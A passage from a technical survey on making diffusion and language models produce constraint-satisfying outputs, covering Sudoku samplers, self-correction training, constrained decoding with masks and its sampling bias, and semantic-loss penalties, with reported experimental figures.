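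Training also has to cover the noise levels the sampler uses. If each of 81 cells gets an independent random noise level between 0 and 1, the average over the board almost always lies between 0.44 and 0.56, but sampling starts with an average of 1 and ends at 0. With the best order, a model trained with independent noise levels solved only 1.8% of the hard puzzles. Wewer and colleagues reached 51.6% by drawing the average first and then spreading it over the cells.

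Generating one cell at a time still leaves early mistakes in place. *Inference-Time Scaling in Diffusion Models through Iterative Partial Refinement* (Kang, Yoon and Ahn, 2026) lets the sampler revise them. The method takes a finished board, replaces a random quarter of the cells, excluding the clues, with noise, and regenerates them from the rest. It uses no verifier or further training. After 50 rounds, the share of valid boards on the hard puzzles rose from 55.8% to 75.0%.

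The result depends on how many cells are replaced and which ones. Replacing a tenth of the cells per round gave 72.6% after 50 rounds. Replacing half gave 54.2%, slightly less than no refinement, probably because too little of the board remained to guide the new cells. Replacing the same cells every time gave 57.0%. The method uses about 12 times as much computation as generating the first board, so if a verifier is available, one could instead generate a dozen new boards and keep a valid one.

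### Changing only the sampler

Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret (2026) give the clearest evidence about the two causes in *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct*. They represent a Sudoku board as 729 numbers, as described earlier, and train a small 0.8-million-parameter network with squared error to predict the clean board. In their main test, the board has 21 random clues, and any completion that obeys the rules counts as valid.

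Their baseline is the standard sampler of denoising diffusion probabilistic models, or DDPM. Let $\hat{y}$ be the network's prediction of the clean board from the current state $z_t$, where $t$ counts down to 0. The next state is

$$z_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{y} + B_t\,(z_t - \alpha_t\hat{y}) + \text{a little new noise}.$$

The middle term carries over the part of the current state that the prediction does not explain. That part may include useful detail in an image, but on a Sudoku board it may be left over from a wrong digit.

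The alternative, which they call Tweedie reprojection, drops that term and adds fresh noise at full strength:

$$z_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{y} + \beta_{t-1}\epsilon.$$

The old state now affects the new one only through the network's prediction.

An invented example shows how much the middle term can matter. Halfway through a run of 200 steps, $B_t$ is about 0.98. Suppose the state of one cell is 0.9 for the digit 4 and 0.1 for the digit 7, while the network correctly favors 7, with 0.7 against 0.3. Before new noise is added, DDPM moves the cell to 0.89 for the 4 and 0.11 for the 7, while reprojection moves it to 0.21 and 0.50. If the network kept predicting 7, DDPM would still change the cell to a 7 over many steps. But the network's next prediction starts from a state that still looks like a 4.

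With the same trained networks, reprojection raised the share of valid boards from 31% to 95%, as the table shows. The last two columns are for networks also trained with self-correction. All figures are percentages of single attempts that succeeded, and the maze results come from one run.

| Task | DDPM | Reprojection | DDPM after self-correction | Reprojection after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
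| Sudoku, 21 clues | 31 | 95 | 87 | 98 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 5 | 26 | 22 | 49 |
| 14 queens, 7 given | 53 | 83 | 74 | 89 |
| 7×7 Latin square, 14 cells given | 71 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Connections in a 12-node graph | 80 | 97 | 88 | 99 |
| Maze-Hard, any valid path | 13 | 41 | 7 | 91 |

Most of DDPM's failures on the 21-clue puzzles came close to satisfying the constraints. Only 4.5% of the cells it filled in were part of a violation, which is about four cells per invalid board. The numbers in each cell were also very close to a clean digit, so the violations came from clear digits that conflicted with each other.

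Drozdova and colleagues also applied reprojection to the ordinary diffusion model that Wewer and colleagues had released. The share of hard puzzles it solved rose from 0.8% to 65.7%, more than the 51.6% that a different network had achieved with the best generation order. The model had learned much of Sudoku, even though it had seemed to learn only superficial solutions.

Further tests rule out simpler explanations. With 5,000 steps instead of 200, DDPM still produced valid boards only about 29% of the time, while reprojection reached 100%. Making DDPM's noise stronger or weaker did not close the gap. Drozdova and colleagues also computed both updates from the same states, before adding noise. States where only reprojection gave a valid board were much more common than states where only DDPM did.

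Another sampler, which adds strong noise early and reduces it near the end, reached 81% on the 21-clue puzzles without retraining. But it needs careful tuning. In validation runs on Sudoku-Extreme, raising its noise setting from 14 to 20 lowered the share of valid boards from 17.7% to 1.0%.

The best sampler also depends on whether the model gets clues. In the earlier Sudoku study, Drozdova found that DDPM and a closely related sampler worked best when the model generated boards from scratch. When the model had clues, samplers with gradually decreasing noise became competitive.

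### Training on the model's own predictions

DDPM's remaining weakness is a mismatch between training and sampling. The network trains on noisy copies of valid boards, but during sampling it receives states shaped by its own earlier predictions. *ReflexFlow* (2025) describes the same mismatch in flow models, where each prediction error shifts the next input and errors build up over the steps. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias, and *SOAR* (2026) recounts that researchers first identified it in language models trained with teacher forcing.

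Drozdova and colleagues address it with self-correction training, which adds a second prediction to each training example:

1. Add noise to a valid board and let the network predict the clean board.
2. Add a smaller or equal amount of noise to this prediction, which may contain wrong digits.
3. Let the network predict again, and penalise the squared distance to the original valid board.

The loss also includes the ordinary denoising error of the first prediction, with a weight of 0.1. Each training step takes about 1.4 times as much compute as before, and sampling takes the same amount. The method needs no verifier, unlike the reinforcement learning that Zhu and colleagues use for video models.

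Self-correction raised DDPM from 31% to 87% on the 21-clue puzzles. Training on the network's own mistakes seems to work better than training on arbitrary ones. In a shorter comparison, DDPM produced 34% valid boards after ordinary training, 64% after training on boards with a fifth of the cells replaced by random digits, and 78% after self-correction. Adding random noise to the inputs barely helped. In the full setting, training on longer stretches of DDPM sampling reached 78%, less than the 87% from a single extra prediction.

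The maze result shows why the method shouldn't be judged by one sampler. Self-correction lowered the rate of valid paths from 13% to 7% with DDPM but raised it from 41% to 91% with reprojection.

The network could still reach other solutions, even though training pushed each prediction towards one stored board. On 50 puzzles with 297 solutions in total, reprojection found 139 of them in 1,000 attempts per puzzle, both with and without self-correction.

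### How much of the blame belongs to the loss

The sampler comparison shows that, for the 21-clue puzzles, a network can learn the rules of Sudoku from a loss that barely changes when a digit is wrong. Both samplers use the same network, which has learned enough from this loss to solve 95% of the puzzles.

The training objective still contributes to DDPM's failures. It evaluates the network only on noisy copies of valid boards, so the network gets little training in recovering from invalid ones. But self-correction kept the squared error and changed mainly the inputs, so the choice of inputs mattered more here than the insensitivity of squared error to a single cell.

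On harder tasks, the network causes more of the errors. Reprojection solved only 26% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, or 49% after self-correction, whereas the recursive network of Glass and colleagues solved 96.7%. It is unclear how much the network contributes to violations of the exact ratios that Han and colleagues tested, because they did not try changing the sampler in this way.

Reprojection is mainly a diagnostic tool. It discards whatever the prediction does not explain, which may include texture and other fine detail in photographs. Even with exact predictions, it is not guaranteed to reproduce the distribution of the data. In 500,000 attempts from scratch, it found 24.6% of the 365,596 solutions to the 14-queens puzzle. About a quarter of the attempts were valid, and they would have found about 29% of the solutions if each solution had been equally likely.

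### Testing the denoiser and the sampler separately

One can test the denoiser without running a sampler by adding noise to valid boards at several levels, having the network predict each clean board once, and running the verifier on the predictions. In the tests by Drozdova and colleagues, the predictions stayed valid at noise levels where reading the digits directly from the noisy board gave an invalid result. If the predictions are invalid even at low noise, the network has not learned the rule well enough. At high noise, the test is inconclusive when several boards are possible, because even a perfect network would predict their average.

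The easiest way to test the sampler is to replace it with another. If reprojection produces many more valid outputs from the same checkpoint, the network contains information that the standard sampler doesn't use. If validity stays low with every sampler, the network is the more likely cause. Varying the number of steps is also useful. A validity rate that keeps rising as steps are added suggests that the steps were too large, while a flat rate, such as DDPM's 29% at 5,000 steps, suggests another cause.

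For each sample that ends up invalid, running the verifier on the network's clean prediction at every step shows where the failure arose. If no prediction was ever valid, the denoiser failed. If a valid prediction appeared and later disappeared, the network produced a solution but the process did not keep it. Drozdova and colleagues applied this test to reprojection. In a batch of 256 attempts to generate 14-queens boards from scratch, none of the failed attempts had contained a valid prediction. On Sudoku-Extreme, 62% of the failed attempts had contained one at some point.

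A repair test shows whether the model can recover from errors. Kang and colleagues swapped up to nine pairs of cells in valid boards and then applied their refinement procedure. Boards with few swaps became valid again within a few rounds, and the others were still improving after 50 rounds. A model that passes this test but often generates invalid boards probably needs a sampler that revises earlier choices.

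The mismatch between training and sampling can also be measured as a ratio. *MemDLM* (2026), which studies masked diffusion models for text, divides the loss on states the model reached by itself by the loss on real examples with the same share of hidden tokens. For an ordinary model, this ratio rose steeply towards the end of generation. The same calculation works with squared error at matching noise levels. It is most reliable for inputs with only one valid output, because otherwise the ratio also rises when the model is generating a valid output that differs from the reference.

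For small problems, an exact calculation can replace the network. A program that can list every valid output can calculate the exact average for any noisy state, as Aithal and colleagues did for single numbers using the true score. The 14-queens puzzle, with 365,596 solutions, is small enough for this. If the sampler still produces violations with exact predictions, the cause is its steps or its update rule. If the violations disappear, they came from the network's errors, which the sampler may have amplified.

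## Enforcing the constraint while generating

A better sampler can raise a diffusion model's validity rate, but it can't guarantee that every output is valid. If a program can check the rules, running it during generation can provide that guarantee without retraining the model.

### Masking forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary.
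2. A rule checker reads the text so far and determines which tokens may come next.
3. The decoder sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

In an example from Kim, a model choosing between the variables x, y and z gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the program has declared only x and y, the mask removes z, the most likely choice, and the other two probabilities each become 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

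### Rules that apply to unfinished text

To choose the mask, the checker has to determine whether the text so far can still be extended into a valid output. This is easy for many rules about programs and data formats. A parser can track open brackets, a list of declared variables gives the names in scope, and a type checker can reject a number where the program requires a string.

A Sudoku checker that only forbids digits already in the same row, column or box can let the model reach a board that cannot be completed. Suppose the model writes 1 to 9 in order in the top row, and then 4 5 6 1 2 3 in the second. The checker allows all of these digits, but the second row still needs 7, 8 and 9, which the top right box already contains. The mistake was the 1 in the fourth cell of the second row, which broke no rule when the model wrote it. To catch it, the checker would have to search for a way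 to complete the board before allowing each digit. A solver can do this quickly for a 9×9 board, but similar searches can take far too long for larger problems. In a power grid, the balance at a bus depends on voltages that the model may not have written yet, so the checker would have to solve the grid's equations.

A length limit causes a similar problem even for simple grammars. A model can keep opening braces, each of which is allowed, until too few tokens remain to close them. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) limited outputs to 128 tokens and reports that ordinary masking produced valid JSON only 95.3% of the time in one test. The paper's new mask also checks whether a valid ending fits into the remaining tokens, which raised the rate to 100%. Generation was 10% slower with this mask than with no mask, and 8% slower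 with ordinary masking.

### How masking changes the choice among valid outputs

Masking does not give the same distribution as drawing complete outputs and throwing away the invalid ones. Dang and colleagues show this with a model that writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rule is that exactly one digit must be 1, so the valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100. Filtering complete outputs makes each of them equally common, at 1/3. Masking gives these probabilities:

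```
start --- 0 (1/2) --- 0 (1/2) --- 1 (1)    001: 1/4
      |           |
      |           +-- 1 (1/2) --- 0 (1)    010: 1/4
      |
      +-- 1 (1/2) --- 0 (1) ----- 0 (1)    100: 1/2
```

The mask leaves the probability of each first digit at one half because both are allowed, even though two valid outputs begin with 0 and only one begins with 1. The distortion can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), 16 of 17 valid strings begin with 1 and the other is 00000. Masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

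Let $a_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$. Masking gives a valid output $y$ the probability

$$q_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{q(y)}{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_T},$$

whereas filtering divides every valid output's probability by the same validity rate $Z$. The divisor for masking depends on the path, and here it is 1/2 for 001 and 010 but 1/4 for 100.

Sampling from the filtered distribution token by token requires multiplying each token's probability by the chance of a valid ending after that token and dividing by the same chance before it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives this rule from Bayes' theorem. In the example, the chance of a valid ending is 3/8 at the start and 1/2 after a 0, so the probability of starting with 0 should be 1/2 × (1/2)/(3/8) = 2/3.

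In ordinary text, the same bias leads to awkward continuations. Kim and colleagues consider a ban on the word "malaria". Filtering makes a beginning such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, because the banned word often follows. Masking leaves the beginning as likely as before and then forces a different ending.

### Drawing outputs until one passes

Rejection sampling produces the filtered distribution exactly and works with any rule that a verifier can check on finished outputs, but it takes an average of $1/Z$ draws per valid output. When Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text to contain "amazing", only 0.23% of samples from the language model Gemma-2B met the requirement, so each accepted text took about 435 draws on average. A 99% chance of getting at least one would take about 2,000 draws.

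If validity rates differ between inputs, estimating the number of draws needed from the average rate can give a figure that is far too low. The earlier model almost never solves one of every ten puzzles, and needs 1,000 draws on average for that puzzle. The average over all ten is therefore about 101 draws, whereas an estimate from the model's average validity rate of 90% would be 1.1.

Making valid outputs more common before filtering reduces the number of draws needed, but it may change which valid outputs appear. Prompting Gemma to use "amazing" increased the acceptance rate but made the texts less varied, and the word usually appeared near the beginning. Kim and colleagues instead trained the model towards the filtered distribution and then used rejection sampling on its outputs. This raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, or 2.4 draws per accepted text, and the accepted texts had a KL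 divergence of 0.63 nats from the filtered distribution. The divergence was 6.06 nats for a sampler that forced "amazing" as the last token if it had not appeared earlier.

### Why a token model cannot always match the filter

Kim and colleagues prove that a model cannot, in general, make the filter unnecessary by learning the filtered distribution perfectly. Their proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for deciding whether a solution exists.

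The proof uses a model that writes a logical formula followed by a true or false value for each variable. The verifier accepts the output if the values make the formula true, which is easy to check. After filtering, a formula can appear only if some set of values satisfies it. If a token-by-token model had exactly this distribution, one could quickly tell whether any formula has a solution by checking whether the model gives it a probability above zero. But these formulas are 3SAT problems, and no fast method for solving them exists if P ≠ NP.

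The theorem covers any model that computes each token's probability in polynomial time, which includes ordinary transformers. It also implies that no fast mask can block every dead end for such a rule. But it concerns the hardest cases and exact agreement, so it does not rule out good approximations. An exact solution exists for some simpler combinations of rules and models, such as a finite automaton (a checker with a fixed number of internal states) paired with a model that predicts each token from only the previous few. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses a similar calculation to sample exactly from a diffusion model's predictions at one step under a finite-automaton rule.

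### Correcting the bias

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the filtered distribution by extending several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. The sampler draws each particle's next token under the mask and weights the particle by $a_t$, the probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. It then redraws the particles in proportion to their weights, so particles that lost much probability to the mask tend to disappear. In the binary example, a particle that starts with 1 gets a weight of 1/2 at the second digit, because half of the model's probability was on a forbidden 1. The correction requires more than one particle, and with many particles the three valid outputs become equally common.

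This method detects a bad beginning only when the mask starts to remove probability. Dang and colleagues therefore add an estimate of how likely a valid ending is. Calculating this with the language model would mean summing over all possible endings, so they train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, on samples from the language model. If the rule is a finite automaton, they can combine it with the simpler model and sum over all endings efficiently.

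They tested the methods on 500 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had to translate into database queries. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right result.

| Particles | Ordinary masking | Masking with a length check | Hidden Markov model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement came from using several particles. Increasing the number from one to eight raised the accuracy of ordinary masking by 7.4 points, while the estimate of valid endings added at most 2.5 points when the number of particles was held fixed. The estimate also made generation three to ten times slower per token, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

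### Valid outputs with wrong answers

Enforcing an output's format does not ensure that the answer is correct. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave each of three language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one condition the prompt asked for the answer in JSON, and in another a mask enforced the format.

| | Format requested in the prompt | Format enforced by a mask |
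|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that can read only valid JSON would get about the same number of right answers with or without the mask, since the difference between 12.0% and 11.0% is within the margin of error. But it can detect a malformed output and try again, whereas it would accept a wrong answer in the right format. These figures are averages, and the effect differed between models. SmolLM2, the largest of the three, became more accurate with the mask.

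Accuracy fell much more when Qwen2.5-1.5B had to enter meetings in a calendar. All its entries were valid with or without the mask, but the mask lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking by itself cannot have this effect. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) proves that masking never lowers expected accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the required format stay the same and the mask allows the right answer. This follows from the formula above, because the product of the $a_t$ is at most 1, so masking makes every valid output at least as likely as before. Something else must therefore have differed in the calendar test. The mask may have rejected spacing or field orders that the validity check accepts, or the software may have behaved differently. SmolLM2's accuracy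 under the mask did change when Ray switched to another program for running the models.

### Reasoning before the format applies

A mask can lower accuracy if it prevents the model from working through the problem. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. This table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 competition mathematics problems for three of their six models.

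| Parameters | No format | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

By contrast, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking for the format lowered the scores of six open-weight models by 3.9 points on average, and the mask by only 1.6. The difference probably depends on where the model can reason. In Reddy and colleagues' example, the required JSON has a single field, for the final answer. A model only asked for this format can still write out its working first, but the mask makes it answer immediately. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the reasoning was part of the structured output. Nguyen and colleagues kept the written reasoning the same and masked only the final answer, which raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points on a task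 of joining the last letters of names.

Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a draft without a mask. It then receives the question and its draft, and writes the final output under the mask. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this method raised the share of answers that were both right and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the largest model.

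They attribute the gain to a lower "projection tax", the sum of $-\log a_t$ over the output. A draft makes the required braces and field names more probable, so the mask removes less probability. But a high tax does not necessarily distort the answers. If every valid output begins with the same characters, the mask divides all their probabilities by the same number at those steps and does not change which answer is more likely. In that case, rejection sampling would give equally poor answers after many more draws. The draft seems more likely to help mainly by letting the model reason before it answers.

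*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids the second pass by letting the model reason freely and switching the mask on when a trigger token appears. This adds only 5 to 20 tokens to the output. All of these methods use a mask for the final output, so they can enforce only rules that a checker can apply to unfinished text.

### Training a model that relies on the mask

If a mask will always remove forbidden tokens, the model doesn't need to learn to avoid them. In *Constraint-Aware Training*, Kim splits the cross-entropy of each token accordingly. Let $c$ be the text so far, $S$ the set of allowed tokens and $y$ the token in the training example. Then

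$$-\log q(y \mid c) = -\log q(S \mid c) \;-\; \log \frac{q(y \mid c)}{q(S \mid c)}.$$

The first term on the right is the loss from probability on forbidden tokens, just as $-\log Z$ is for a whole output. The second is the loss from probability on allowed tokens other than the one in the training example. In the example where x, y and z have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the total loss is 1.20 nats if the training example contains x. Of this, 0.51 comes from the forbidden z and 0.69 from the even split between x and y.

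Constraint-aware training drops the first term. The loss then depends only on the probabilities after masking, so the score for z receives no gradient. For the earlier data, in which x is four times as common as y, probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for x, y and z now give the same loss as 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

This also deals with the bias of masking if the goal is to match the training data. The new loss, summed over an output, is the negative log-probability of that output under the masked sampler. If 001, 010 and 100 are equally common in the data, a model trained this way learns to start with 1 a third of the time. *GrammarRL* (2026) also trains the masked model, but with rewards for complete outputs.

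#### Why the model can be smaller

Kim proves that dropping the first term can reduce the size a model needs. A transformer summarises the text so far in a hidden state, a list of $w$ numbers, and a final linear layer turns this into a score for each token. Suppose the rule can allow any $m$ tokens from a pool of at least $2m+1$, depending on the text. To reproduce every possible distribution over the allowed tokens as closely as desired, the final layer needs a width of at least

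$$w = m-1 \text{ with constraint-aware training}, \qquad w = 2m \text{ with ordinary training.}$$

For example, if two of five names are allowed, a model trained with the constraint needs to pass only one number to its final layer. The layer can multiply that number by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get the five scores. Any two scores then differ by a multiple of the number, so it can set any ratio between the probabilities of the two allowed names. Ordinary training also has to put the allowed names above the other three. A single number can only rank the five names in increasing or decreasing order, so it can't put the second and fourth on top. Being able to put any pair on top takes four numbers.

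The theorem assumes that the rest of the network can produce any hidden state. To see whether the advantage appears in practice, Kim trained small transformers on an artificial language with 61 variable names, 12 of which are in scope at a time. For this language, the theorem gives a minimum width of 11 with constraint-aware training and 24 with ordinary training. With constraint-aware training, the excess loss dropped from 0.01 nats at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11. With ordinary training, it stayed above 0.8 nats at widths under 24 and was still 0.05 at width 64.

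Applying the mask to both models gives a fairer comparison. At width 64, the ordinary model's excess loss after masking was 0.027 nats, compared with 0.0005 for the other model. Choosing evenly among the 12 allowed names would give an excess loss of 0.28 nats, so the ordinary model had also learned most of the preferences. When the same 12 names were always in scope, the two methods did about equally well at width 12.

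In another test, the model had to evaluate an arithmetic formula to know which of five groups of names was allowed. Ordinary models' excess loss fell from 1.1 nats with two layers to 0.53 with eight. Constraint-aware models got close to zero with only two layers. But over 99% of the ordinary models' excess loss came from forbidden names, and masking those names reduced it to about 0.002 nats.

Constraint-aware training also needed less data on the variable-name task. With 2.4 million training pairs, it had a lower loss after masking than ordinary training had with 36 million. Kim proves that constraint-aware training needs no more data than ordinary training, but only under assumptions that real training may not meet.

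All of these models were tiny, with a vocabulary of 134 tokens and at most eight layers. The hidden states of large language models usually have thousands of dimensions, so the width limit may matter less for them. The method also needs a rule that a checker can apply at every step, and the mask must stay on whenever the model is used. In the formula test, the constraint-aware models gave the most probability to the allowed group only about one time in five, no better than guessing.

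## Adding a constraint penalty to the training loss

If no mask will be available, one can do the opposite of constraint-aware training and make violations more expensive. A constraint penalty adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + w\,V.$$

Here $V$ measures the violation, and the weight $w$ sets how much it counts. A verifier's yes or no cannot serve as $V$ directly, because gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Besides a smooth $V$ and a weight, the designer has to choose whether to apply the penalty to predictions for the training examples, to inputs without a reference answer, or to the model's own samples.

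### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, consider a network that gives each yes-or-no variable $i$ a probability $p_i$, and treat the variables as independent. Their semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$V = -\log \sum_{y \in C}\; \prod_{i:\,y_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,y_i=0} (1-p_i).$$

The sum is the total probability of the valid outputs, so $V$ is $-\log Z$, the cost of invalid outputs calculated earlier. ($Z$ is also the expected reward if a verifier gives 1 to valid outputs and 0 to all others.)

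Suppose exactly one of three variables must be true, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Valid output | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the first is true | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Only the second is true | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Only the third is true | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Total | 0.47 |

The semantic loss is $-\log 0.47$, or 0.755 nats. If gradient descent can adjust the three probabilities freely, it initially lowers all three, the second fastest. Once the second has fallen a little, the first starts to rise, and training ends close to (1, 0, 0). The loss therefore favours the answer to which the network already gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct.

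Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a set of natural requirements, one of which is that logically equivalent formulas have the same loss. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth, fail this requirement. When Xu and colleagues tried fuzzy logic on the exactly-one rule, one way of writing the rule always gave 1 and another gave values within 0.01 of 1, so neither provided a usable training signal.

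### What the weight changes

Ordinary cross-entropy already contains the semantic loss. If the reference output $y$ is valid, the identity from earlier gives

$$-\log q(y) - w\log Z = -(1+w)\log Z - \log \frac{q(y)}{Z}.$$

If the second variable is the correct one in the example, the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.18$, or 1.715 nats. Semantic loss accounts for 0.755 of this, and the other 0.960 comes from the probability assigned to other valid answers. The penalty multiplies the semantic part by $1+w$, whereas Kim's constraint-aware training corresponds to $w=-1$ at each token.

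If the model can match an error-free data distribution exactly, the penalty does not change the best solution. It matters when the model has to trade validity against fit. In the earlier two-cell example, a network predicts each cell separately, and the valid answers 1, 2 and 2, 1 are equally common. If $a$ is the probability of a 1 in the first cell and also of a 2 in the second, the loss with the penalty is

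$$-\log\big(a(1-a)\big) - w\log\big(a^2+(1-a)^2\big).$$

For penalty weights $w$ up to 1, the total loss is lowest at $a = 1/2$, so the penalty has no effect. For larger $w$, the network gives one of the two answers a higher probability than the other, and its validity rate is $w/(1+w)$.

| Weight | Validity rate | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.08 |
| 9 | 90% | 3.00 |
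| 99 | 99% | 5.30 |

No finite penalty weight brings the validity rate to 100%. Removing the last few violations greatly increases the likelihood loss, because the network has to give almost no probability to half of the data.

### When semantic loss helps

Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on small networks that predict each variable separately. In one task, the network had to mark the edges of a shortest path in a 4×4 grid with some edges removed. In the other, it had to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others.

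| Task and loss | Variables correct | Whole output matches | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, cross-entropy | 85.9% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 83.1% | 28.5% | 69.9% |
| Rankings, cross-entropy | 75.8% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 72.4% | 13.6% | 55.3% |

The share of valid paths rose sharply, while per-element accuracy fell slightly. Fewer than half of the valid paths matched the reference path, but some of the others may also have been shortest paths.

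Semantic loss needs no reference answer, so it can also use unlabelled inputs. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, it raised a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With labels for all images, it raised accuracy only from 99.34% to 99.36%. A network that fits valid training data almost perfectly has a semantic loss near zero on that data, so the penalty has almost nothing left to correct, even if the network still violates the constraint on new inputs.

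More recent results also show large gains only on some tasks. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), semantic loss raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.02, but it raised the score on Sudoku, one of the most constrained tasks, by 0.11 to 0.15. The paper suggests that training with the ordinary classification loss already leaves invalid combinations with little probability, as the identity above implies.

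Replacing the likelihood loss with a constraint loss is less promising. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) treats likelihood training as itself a constraint, which requires the model to produce exactly the training text. Constraints that are harder to satisfy by chance can give larger gradients, and this one is the hardest to satisfy by chance. A weaker constraint, such as "any valid board", may therefore give a weaker signal for pre-training.

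### Why exact computation is hard

The semantic loss sums over every valid output, so for an empty Sudoku board the sum has 6.67×10²¹ terms. Computing this sum for arbitrary rules is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula.

Some rules allow a shortcut. For "exactly one of three", we can go through the variables in order, tracking the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has. These are 0.4 and 0.6 after the first variable, and 0.2 and 0.5 after the second. After the third, the probability that exactly one is true is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.47, the same answer as before. With a thousand variables, this takes a thousand short steps instead of a thousand products of a thousand factors each.

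Xu and colleagues generalise this by compiling the rule into a circuit of "and" gates, which become multiplications, and "or" gates, which become additions. Multiplying is correct if the inputs of an "and" gate share no variables, and adding is correct if no two inputs of an "or" gate can be true at once. One pass through the circuit gives the probability and another gives its gradient. But for some rules the circuit grows exponentially.

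The shortcut requires the variables to be independent. It can combine all the ways in which exactly one variable is true so far because the next variable has the same probability of being true in each. In a language model, the next token's probability depends on the exact preceding text, so the shortcut can't combine different preceding texts. Even computing the probability of a single later token is #P-hard in general.

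### An approximation around the model's own samples

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, keep the circuits and approximate the model instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a complete output from the model.
2. Replace one token at a time with every alternative, and calculate the probability of each resulting sequence. For a Sudoku board, this takes 81 × 9 = 729 sequences.
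3. From these, calculate the probability of each token at a position given all the other tokens in the sample, including later ones.
4. Treat these new probabilities as independent, and use the circuit to calculate the total probability of valid outputs.

The pseudo-semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that total. Suppose a perfect token model of the two-cell example produces the sample 1, 2. Each digit is certain given the other, so the loss is zero. Treating the cells as independent from the start would incorrectly give an estimated validity rate of 50%.

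The approximation describes only outputs close to the sample. For the language model GPT-2, the approximation's entropy was 35 bits, compared with 81 bits for the model.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the loss on Sudoku puzzles with ten blanks and on finding the lowest-weight path across 12×12 maps from the game Warcraft II.

| Model | Sudoku solved | Valid paths | Cheapest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
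| Separate predictions | 16.8% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Separate predictions, semantic loss | 22.1% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| One element at a time | 22.4% | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| One element at a time, pseudo-semantic loss | 28.2% | 79.0% | 66.0% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Giannoulis and colleagues' token model solved 98.9% of its puzzles without a penalty, by learning from recorded searches. On the Warcraft maps, predicting one edge at a time also increased validity far more than either penalty did.

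The penalty can have effects beyond enforcing the rule. Ahmed and colleagues used it to discourage a list of offensive words in a version of GPT-2 already fine-tuned on its own non-toxic text. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 14.1% to 9.8%. Blocking the listed words during generation, without the penalty, lowered the share only to 10.7%.

### Relaxed counts can accept an invalid mixture

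A cheaper penalty replaces the digits in a rule with their probabilities. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, use one to train networks in which every cell of a grid repeatedly updates its state from the states of other cells. If $p_{i,d}$ is the probability of digit $d$ in cell $i$, the penalty is

$$V = \frac{1}{27}\sum_{U}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\Big(\sum_{i\in U} p_{i,d} - 1\Big)^2,$$

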